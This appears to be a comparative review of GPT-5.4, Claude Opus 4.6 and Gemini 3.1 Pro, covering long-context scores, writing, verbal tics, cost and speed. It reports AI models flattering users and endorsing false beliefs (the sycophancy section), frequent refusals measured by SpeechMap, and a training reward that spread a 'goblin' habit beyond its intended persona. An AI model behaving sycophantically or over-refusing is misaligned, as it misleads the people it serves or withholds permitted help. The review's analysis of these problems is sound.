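| Length of the conversation in tokens | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| 64,000–128,000 | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| 128,000–256,000 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
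| 256,000–512,000 | – | 57.5% |
| 512,000–1 million | – | 36.6% |

GPT-5.4 was hardly better than GPT-5.2 on texts short enough for both to handle. It could accept much longer texts, but it was less than half as accurate on the longest as on those of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

The drop was even steeper on Graphwalks, in which the model traces paths through a long list of connections between points. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on lists of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.4% on lists of more than 256,000. On an easier version, in which the model only has to identify the points that lead directly to a given one, its score fell from 89.8% to 32.4%.

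OpenAI's table has no scores for Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show whether either model used its own million-token window better than GPT-5.4 did.

These tests exaggerate the problem for some kinds of work. They require the model to find everything in the conversation, whereas a coding agent can open a file again or search the project for a name it has forgotten. Decisions that exist only in the conversation are more at risk. If a user says at the start that one database must not change, the agent may overlook the warning after reading half a million tokens of code.

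Compaction avoids very long contexts, but the same warning can still be lost if the shortened version leaves it out. Codex's standard window of 272,000 tokens was a sensible compromise, since it ended roughly where GPT-5.4's accuracy began to fall sharply. Developers could raise the limit and choose when compaction started. Judging by OpenAI's own tests, most had little reason to, and users were better off putting an important instruction in a file that the agent would read again.

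## Which was best at writing and conversation?

Human judges tended to rank Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro above GPT-5.4, which came first only when language models were the judges. Sam Altman called GPT-5.4 his favourite model to talk to. In the same post, which Mowshowitz quotes, he admitted that OpenAI had "missed the mark on model personality for awhile". Most users agreed that GPT-5.4 was an improvement, and one preferred it to Opus 4.6 for editing.

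Users had disliked GPT-5.2's prose and manner. At a developer event in January, a questioner told Altman that people found its writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and that he hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

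OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant, the quick version in ChatGPT, could be preachy and sometimes "cringe". In one example, someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the model begins by assuring them that they are not broken. To fix this, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant two days before GPT-5.4. It was an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, so some comments that week about ChatGPT's new personality may have been about GPT-5.3 Instant rather than GPT-5.4.

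### Editing

Simon Smith called GPT-5.4 the first model that could edit his writing without changing his style. He said its edits were ready to post, whereas Opus 4.6 still removed his voice and left him quite a bit to change. Mowshowitz had not tried GPT-5.4 for this but thought it would be a major improvement if it worked. Every earlier model had failed at it for him, and he had almost stopped asking.

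Smith was a good judge of whether a text still sounded like him, but an editor can also damage the meaning. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which AI assistants changed authors' meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. Such changes are hard to spot in prose that reads smoothly. The paper also cites studies in which AI rewriting reduced the variation in texts' complexity by 21–50%, which may partly explain why AI-edited writing seems generic. These findings are about AI editing in general, but they are a good reason to compare any model's edit with the original.

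### Explanations and technical writing

Kelsey Piper found GPT-5.4's prose "consistently not-annoying", an improvement on GPT-5.2. Tim Kellogg said it might be the first GPT he would trust to write technical documentation, because it was good at understanding and simplifying. The programmer lennx could finally read what Codex wrote. Leo Webb used GPT-5.4 to check his mistakes while teaching himself from a graduate-level physics textbook, and found its reasoning clearer than GPT-5.2's.

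Other people in Mowshowitz's collection preferred Claude's or Gemini's writing. One thought GPT-5.4 wrote less clearly than both Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and had kept some of GPT-5.2's tendency to overcomplicate. Petr Baudis chose Claude for explanations he could skim and understand at once, calling it "no contest". Eleanor Berger considered GPT-5.4 the best model overall but put its style a bit behind Claude's and Gemini's, though she suspected that better instructions could fix that.

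These opinions are mostly compatible, because people who praised GPT-5.4's prose were usually comparing it with earlier GPT models, while those who criticised it were comparing it with its rivals. Even Kellogg added that Opus had long been good at technical documents and that Gemini was too, "sort of", so someone who already used Claude for explanations had little reason to switch.

### Fiction and companionship

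Users attached to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were the hardest to please. One of them, jesski, gave GPT-4o an A+ and GPT-5.4 a "solid B", but after three weeks with Claude, jesski was struck by how effortless it still was to talk to a GPT model. Another thought GPT-5.4's creativity and writing were "still miles away" from those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Two of these users also complained about censorship. Mowshowitz reports that SpeechMap, a project that tests what models refuse to discuss, found that GPT-5.4 refuses quite often, which gives their complaint some support.

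Others enjoyed talking to GPT-5.4. Mzwakhe Sithole had a long conversation with it about books and quoted with approval its comment that one of them might "hit very hard" if he felt he was trying to become equal to something inside himself, but some readers would find that comment unbearable. Mowshowitz said he would hate the personality shown in another admirer's screenshot, and concluded that users would need to customise the model.

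Public votes support GPT-4o's fans on creative writing, at least against GPT-5.2. On the website Arena (2026), visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In the creative-writing ranking of 22 November, GPT-4.5 was 71st and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 92nd, while GPT-5.2 at high effort was 145th.

### Who judged the writing?

Nine months after its release, Opus 4.6 was still seventh in the same ranking, two places above the much newer Claude Fable 5.1. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top 15.

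Expert writers preferred Gemini. Surge AI's *Leaderboards* include Hemingway-bench, in which accomplished writers judge how models handle creative, business and everyday writing tasks. The order of the three models reversed when language models did the judging:

| Ranking | Judges | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway-bench | Expert writers | 4th | 1st | 9th |
| Creative writing on Arena, November 2026 | The public | 7th | Outside the top 15 | Outside the top 15 |
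| Short stories, April 2026 | Language models | 4th | 15th | 1st |

On Hemingway-bench, Gemini had an Elo rating of 1093, Opus 1064 and GPT-5.4 1022. By the standard Elo formula, Gemini would win about 54% of comparisons with Opus and 60% of those with GPT-5.4. Each rating has a margin of error of about 21 points, so Gemini's lead over Opus could be luck, but its lead over GPT-5.4 probably isn't.

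The experts also saw less improvement than ordinary users did. They rated GPT-5.4 32 points above the standard GPT-5.2 and seven points below GPT-5.2 Chat, the latter effectively a tie. This may be because judges read separate pieces of writing, while regular users encounter the same mannerisms all day. A model that drops a few irritating habits can be a great relief to those users even if its individual pieces are no better.

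In the short-story test, each story had to include ten elements, such as a given object, setting and motivation. Language models then compared pairs of stories written to the same requirements. GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort came first of 23 entries, and Gemini was far down the list.

Any bias models have towards prose like their own is a poor explanation for this result by itself, because Gemini models were apparently among the judges. The format may matter more, since GPT-5.4 was good at following precise instructions, and a story that fits in all ten elements can satisfy a checklist even if a human reader finds it laboured. The human rankings are a better guide to which model's writing people will enjoy, although Gemini's position varies between them.

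### Follow-up offers and bullet points

Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a repeated expression or pattern that has little connection to what the conversation needs. GPT-5.4's most unpopular tic was ending its answers with an offer. Andres Rosa compared it to Columbo, the television detective who always turns back to ask one more question. David Jacobson complained that the model followed almost anything with an offer to tell him "the three things that most people miss".

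Another user found that custom instructions, ChatGPT's setting for standing requests, didn't stop these offers or the choppy bullet points. One person thought GPT-5.4 sounded slightly less like a sales pitch than GPT-5.2.

OpenAI does not seem to have considered the offers a fault. In its announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant, it compared two answers to a question about baseball and presented the new model's as the better one. That answer ends with an offer to explain why the off-season felt quieter than expected, which the model calls "actually an interesting signal". The other answer, from GPT-5.2, also ends with an offer.

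Mowshowitz wanted models to stop asking forced follow-up questions every time, and added, "You too, Anthropic." OpenAI addressed the bullet points sooner. In May, its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made overlong or heavily bulleted answers less common.

### Where the goblins came from

Chris Nicholson noticed that GPT-5.4 constantly called things gremlins and goblins "in a chummy tone". At the end of April, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this habit to a mistake in training.

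In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Since GPT-5.1's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

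GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures more often than earlier models had, and OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

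The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit was growing or why it also appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI looked at the scores it had used in reinforcement learning, one of which rewarded answers that suited that personality. It used Codex to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the answers that mentioned them tended to get a higher Nerdy score.

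OpenAI had applied that score only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of the creatures increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop:

1. The Nerdy score rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins.
3. The model produces more answers with goblins.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for further training.
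5. The model learns the habit more firmly and uses it elsewhere.

The evidence that the score encouraged mentions of goblins is strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems. Its account of how they spread is less certain, since it relies partly on the two rates rising together. But OpenAI also searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

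OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy option.

As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub, a few days before explaining the reason. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

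The episode somewhat supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that OpenAI focused too much on its internal scores. A reward for an optional style that accounted for one in 40 responses also changed the model's responses to people who had never chosen that style.

### Sycophancy

Verbal tics are mostly annoying, but sycophancy can mislead people. Wu and colleagues look for it in unsupported agreement, excessive praise, unwarranted moral approval and answers that change under pressure without new evidence. The two problems can occur separately. A model can use a stock phrase every time it corrects a user, or flatter someone without using one.

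Dean Ball found Opus 4.6 "meaningfully more sycophantic" than GPT-5.4 in chat, though he said this mattered much less to him in a coding agent. He went back to Opus 4.5 for comments on his drafts, because it was the only model he had consistently found useful for that. Joey Levine agreed and remembered getting sharp pushback from Opus 4.5.

Sycophancy was also Mowshowitz's biggest worry about Opus 4.6. He considered the model "not bad" in this respect but definitely not near the top, and advised users to phrase their questions neutrally. For example, someone who wants an honest opinion of an essay can ask what is wrong with it without revealing who wrote it.

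Bargov, another user, tested GPT-5.4 by sending it a science news story and pretending to be uncritically excited. It rebutted the story's main conclusions fairly gently. Helen, however, noticed that it now avoided controversial topics instead of arguing about them as GPT-5.2 had. This prevents pointless quarrels but can leave a mistake uncorrected. Rasmus Fonnesbæk pointed to GPT-5.4's poor result on BullshitBench, which tests whether a model challenges nonsensical questions or answers them.

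Measurements do not settle whether Ball was right. According to a passage that Willison quoted in May, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships, the two worst subjects. This shows that Claude had a problem with sycophancy but, without matching figures for GPT-5.4, not that Claude was worse.

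Gemini 3.1 Pro was often sycophantic in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tested personal agents that keep memories. Memory makes sycophancy more serious because an agent that accepts a false belief may build on it later. Gemini's sycophancy rate ranged from 60% to 93%, depending on the test and the harness, and was 15 to 30 percentage points lower in OpenClaw than in another harness, Hermes. GPT-5.5's rate in Hermes was between 69% and 88%, slightly lower than Gemini's on each test. The rate for GPT-6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was between 11% and 20% across both harnesses.

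GPT-5.5's result is a poor guide to GPT-5.4's because OpenAI's models changed so much between versions. Rankings also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. SycEval, which checks whether a model gives in when a user disputes its answer, ranked an earlier Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which is about social approval, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic.

OpenAI's attempt to give its models a more pleasant personality risked making them less reliable. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained five older models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not drop, so a company that checked only those would have missed the problem.

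### Which did people prefer to talk to?

Opus 4.6 led Arena's general chat ranking in April. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) lists the thinking and standard versions of Opus 4.6 first and second, Gemini 3.1 Pro third and GPT-5.4 at high effort sixth. The entry labelled only "GPT-5.4" was 16th, eight places below the chat version of GPT-5.2. These rankings are some evidence against the view of many users that GPT-5.4 had the better personality, although Arena's votes also reflect accuracy and usefulness.

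People can also vote for a model because it flatters them. Wu and colleagues summarise a paper in *Science* that compared 11 models with people and reported three experiments with 2,405 participants. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who received approving advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. They still preferred the approving assistants and trusted them more.

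Opus 4.6 may therefore owe part of its first place to the trait that made Ball go back to Opus 4.5. The effect is probably smaller in creative writing, where voters judge a story and usually have no opinion or decision they want approved.

AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* ranks the three models in the same order as the April votes, with 54.3 for Opus, 52.9 for Gemini and 50.2 for GPT-5.4 on 200 conversations. But all 11 models listed scored between 50.1 and 54.3, and the much older Qwen 2.5 72B beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these scores add little to the case for Opus. Nathan Lambert's remark in Interconnects that Claude felt "warmer" also adds little, because it reflects one person's taste.

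### Group chats

GPT-5.4 was unusually popular with a small community of users who study how models behave with each other, often in group chats of people and several AI systems. One of them, armistice, found that the model could divide its attention between participants and switch between short and long messages even when everyone else was writing long ones. By contrast, armistice called the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 "viciously antisocial".

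In one experiment, armistice's group asked every bot on their Discord server to question GPT-5.4 at the same time, and it answered coherently. Another user in Mowshowitz's collection thought it was at its best in group chats. antra described it as GPT-5.1 "grown up", but also as a bit of a teenager in its attitude to Claude.

These observers knew which model they were talking to and mainly compared it with OpenAI's earlier models. Armistice still thought the older Claude Opus 4 was better with people, and worried that GPT-5.4 might not always be honest because it was "a bit of a smooth talker".

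## How did speed and cost compare?

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest of the three models and generated text the fastest. GPT-5.4 cost about half as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, but which of the two was cheaper on a real job depended on how much thinking the user asked for. Subscribers rarely saw per-token prices and noticed the cost only when they reached a usage limit.

### From tokens to dollars

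Suppose a developer sends a model 100,000 tokens of code to review, and the model generates 20,000 tokens, including its thinking. At list prices, the job costs:

| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.20 | $0.24 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.25 | $0.30 | $0.55 |
| Opus 4.6 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The table's costs are based on all three models using the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. Opus is cheaper than GPT-5.4 if it uses less than 55% as many tokens. At exactly 55%, or 55,000 input and 11,000 output tokens, Opus costs $0.55, the same as GPT-5.4.

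An agent can save that much because its harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, so a model that finishes in fewer steps saves on input as well as output. There is much less to save on a single question. The 100,000-token prompt alone costs $0.50 with Opus, so Opus would have to answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens, a tenth of what GPT-5.4 used, to cost less than GPT-5.4.

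Caching makes output an even larger share of the cost. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged a tenth of their normal input price for cached text. If 90,000 of the 100,000 input tokens were cached, the job would cost about $0.28 with Gemini, $0.35 with GPT-5.4 and $0.60 with Opus, excluding any charge for storing the text. Output would make up more than 80% of each bill.

Failed attempts cost money too. If GPT-5.4 succeeded only half the time, it would cost $1.10 per finished job, more than Opus would cost if it always succeeded.

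### What Artificial Analysis paid

Artificial Analysis publishes how much it spends to run its whole Intelligence Index on each model, and this amount reflects the tokens the model uses. The table combines costs quoted by Mowshowitz with token counts from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026), its February post on Gemini, and Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* (2026).

| Model and setting | Output tokens | Cost | Index score |
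|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 million | $892 | 57 |
| Opus 4.6, thinking off | 11 million | $1,451 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh effort | 121 million | $2,951 | 57 |
| Opus 4.6, max effort | 157 million | $4,970 | 53 |

Opus cost 68% more than GPT-5.4 at max effort, but it cost only half as much as GPT-5.4 in what Mowshowitz calls "normal mode", apparently the version with thinking off. Output tokens, at $25 per million, accounted for about $3,900 of Opus's max-effort bill and $275 of its normal-mode bill. Input cost about $1,100 in both modes, so nearly all of the difference between the two bills came from thinking.

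The cheaper setting also scored seven points lower, and comparing it with GPT-5.4 at its highest effort is unfair because GPT-5.4 would also have been cheaper at a lower setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-5.5, cost about $1,200 to test at medium effort, roughly a third of its cost at xhigh, and scored only three points lower than at xhigh.

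Gemini was cheaper than Opus even with Opus's thinking turned off, and scored 11 points higher. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company believed GPT-5.4 still cost less than comparable frontier models. GPT-5.4 did cost less than Opus, but not less than Gemini.

In March, readers could find two very different costs for Opus at max effort. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) first gave $2,486 and 58 million output tokens, but the later figures are $4,970 and 157 million. The extra 99 million tokens would cost $2,475, which is almost the entire increase, so the output count changed rather than prices or input. Artificial Analysis' April post doesn't explain the change.

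The revision changed Opus at max effort from cheaper than GPT-5.4 to much more expensive. The Batch's *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* used the old figure, while Mowshowitz used the new one.

**GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.** OpenAI had said that GPT-5.4's greater efficiency would offset some of its higher price. On the index, it used 7% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.2, just enough to cancel the increase in the output price. The total cost of running the index still rose by 28%, from $2,304 to $2,951, because input cost more. The higher input price explains about $210 of the extra $650, so GPT-5.4 must also have processed many more input tokens, perhaps because it took more steps on the agent tasks.

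An ordinary developer might have seen a smaller increase, because these totals ignore the discount for cached input, which Artificial Analysis (2026) did not count until June. The discount would have narrowed Gemini's cost advantage over GPT-5.4, but even if all input had been free, GPT-5.4 would have cost about 2.7 times as much as Gemini, compared with 3.3 times in the published totals.

### Why a faster model can finish later

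At launch, GPT-5.4 generated 74 tokens per second, compared with 47 for Opus and 114 for Gemini. Mowshowitz considered GPT-5.4's speed quite good for a model of its quality, and deliberately left Gemini out of that comparison.

These speeds don't show how long a user waits, because a model may generate thousands of thinking tokens before the first word of its answer. The total time for a reply is roughly

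waiting time + (length of the answer / speed)

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4* gives a wait of 162 seconds at xhigh effort and about three seconds at low. The company's pages on Opus and Gemini give the same types of measurements. The speeds in this table are more recent than the launch figures and differ slightly. The last column uses the formula.

| Model and setting | Wait before the answer | Tokens per second | Time for a 1,000-token answer |
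|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 3 seconds | 64 | 19 seconds |
| Opus 4.6, thinking off | 2 seconds | 46 | 24 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 seconds | 108 | 24 seconds |
| Opus 4.6, max effort | 28 seconds | 50 | 48 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh effort | 162 seconds | 68 | 177 seconds |

GPT-5.4 was either the fastest or the slowest of the three models, depending on its setting. At xhigh it generated text faster than Opus at max effort, but it started so much later that it would finish first only if the answer were longer than about 25,000 tokens.

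At the launch speeds, generating all the output for the index one token after another would take Gemini about 140 hours, GPT-5.4 about 450 and Opus at max effort about 930. Opus would therefore need about twice as long as GPT-5.4 for this set of hard tasks, although it was much quicker to answer an ordinary prompt.

Opus's adaptive thinking probably explains this. The model adjusts how long it thinks, so it can answer an easy question quickly and use far more tokens on a difficult one. Adaptive thinking and different effort settings may also explain why Every found GPT-5.4 faster than Opus and Petr Baudis found it slower.

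Agents also spend time waiting for their tools. A model that needs six web pages waits six times if it requests them one at a time, but only twice if it requests three at once. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 needed fewer rounds of tool requests than GPT-5.2 on Toolathlon. The customer that tested GPT-5.4 on property-tax websites said it finished sessions about three times as fast as earlier computer-use models and used about 70% fewer tokens. Neither result compares it with Opus or Gemini.

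### Paying for more speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both sold faster versions of their models. A "fast" setting in Codex made GPT-5.4 up to 1.5 times as fast, and developers could get the same speed through the API at twice the normal price. Anthropic's fast mode made Opus up to 2.5 times as fast, for $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. That was six times its normal price.

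At best, these options brought GPT-5.4 to about 111 tokens per second and Opus to about 118, close to Gemini's normal speed of 114. The code review in the first example would cost $1.10 with the faster GPT-5.4 and $6.00 with the faster Opus, compared with $0.44 for Gemini. Few people would pay that much for Opus unless a programmer was waiting for it to finish.

For jobs that could wait, OpenAI offered the opposite trade. Its batch and flex options halved the price of GPT-5.4.

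### Surcharges on long prompts

When a prompt exceeded 272,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's input price doubled to $5 per million tokens and its output price rose by half to $22.50. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* specifies that the higher prices apply to the full session, not just to the tokens above the threshold. A request with 272,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens cost $0.83. With 1,000 more input tokens, it cost $1.59.

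Google's surcharge started at 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's had started at the same point, but the company dropped it on 13 March. This surprised Willison (2026), since OpenAI and Google still charged extra. The table shows the cost of a request with 10,000 output tokens.

| Input tokens | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 before 13 March | Opus 4.6 from 13 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | $0.53 | $0.42 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
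| 250,000 | $0.78 | $1.18 | $2.88 | $1.50 |
| 500,000 | $2.73 | $2.18 | $5.38 | $2.75 |

GPT-5.4 was the cheapest of the three for prompts between 200,000 and 272,000 tokens, where Google's surcharge applied and OpenAI's did not. Above that range, GPT-5.4 had a price advantage over Opus until Anthropic changed its pricing eight days after GPT-5.4's release. For a 500,000-token prompt, GPT-5.4 cost about half as much as Opus before the change, and the difference was two cents afterward.

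At nearly equal prices, Opus was probably the better choice for very long prompts. Anthropic reported that Opus scored 78.3% on the second version of the MRCR test at a million tokens, while OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% at 512,000 to a million tokens. The companies may have run the test differently, but the gap is large.

Long prompts can occasionally save money. One customer quoted by Anthropic raised its limit for Opus from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that its agent used fewer tokens overall. An agent that keeps earlier information in its context doesn't have to look it all up again. However, Anthropic chose the testimonial, which gives no figure for the savings.

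### Subscription limits

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee until they use up their allowance, so the size of the allowance matters more than the price per token. Several early users of GPT-5.4 kept reaching their usage limits on Claude. While using GPT-5.4, one commenter on Mowshowitz's review ran out of Claude for the week and "didn't miss it at all".

Nathan Lambert reported in Interconnects that he sometimes hit his Claude limit but had never come close to his Codex limit, even with the fast setting always on and effort at xhigh. However, he paid $200 a month for ChatGPT and $100 for Claude, which skews the comparison in OpenAI's favour. Somebody on OpenAI's $20 Plus plan could have had a very different experience.

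Lambert attributed the difference to OpenAI's models getting steadily better at reaching the same result with fewer tokens. The index partly supports this, since Opus at max effort used 30% more output tokens than GPT-5.4. But a company also decides how much use to include for a given fee, and OpenAI had a reason to be generous while it was trying to win programmers back from Claude Code.

In mid-March, Anthropic began letting subscribers to its Max, Team and Enterprise plans use the million-token window in Claude Code without paying for extra usage.

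Users disagreed about how generous OpenAI's limits were. Baudis complained that his weekly ChatGPT quota was "disappearing faster than before" and blamed the more expensive model. If OpenAI had tied quotas to its API prices, the same number of tokens would have used 7% to 43% more of his allowance than with GPT-5.2, depending on the mix of input and output. Knud Berthelsen called the limit more generous, even with extended thinking always on. The two may have been judging different things, since Baudis was comparing GPT-5.4 with his earlier use of ChatGPT, while Berthelsen mentioned the limit in a comparison with Opus.
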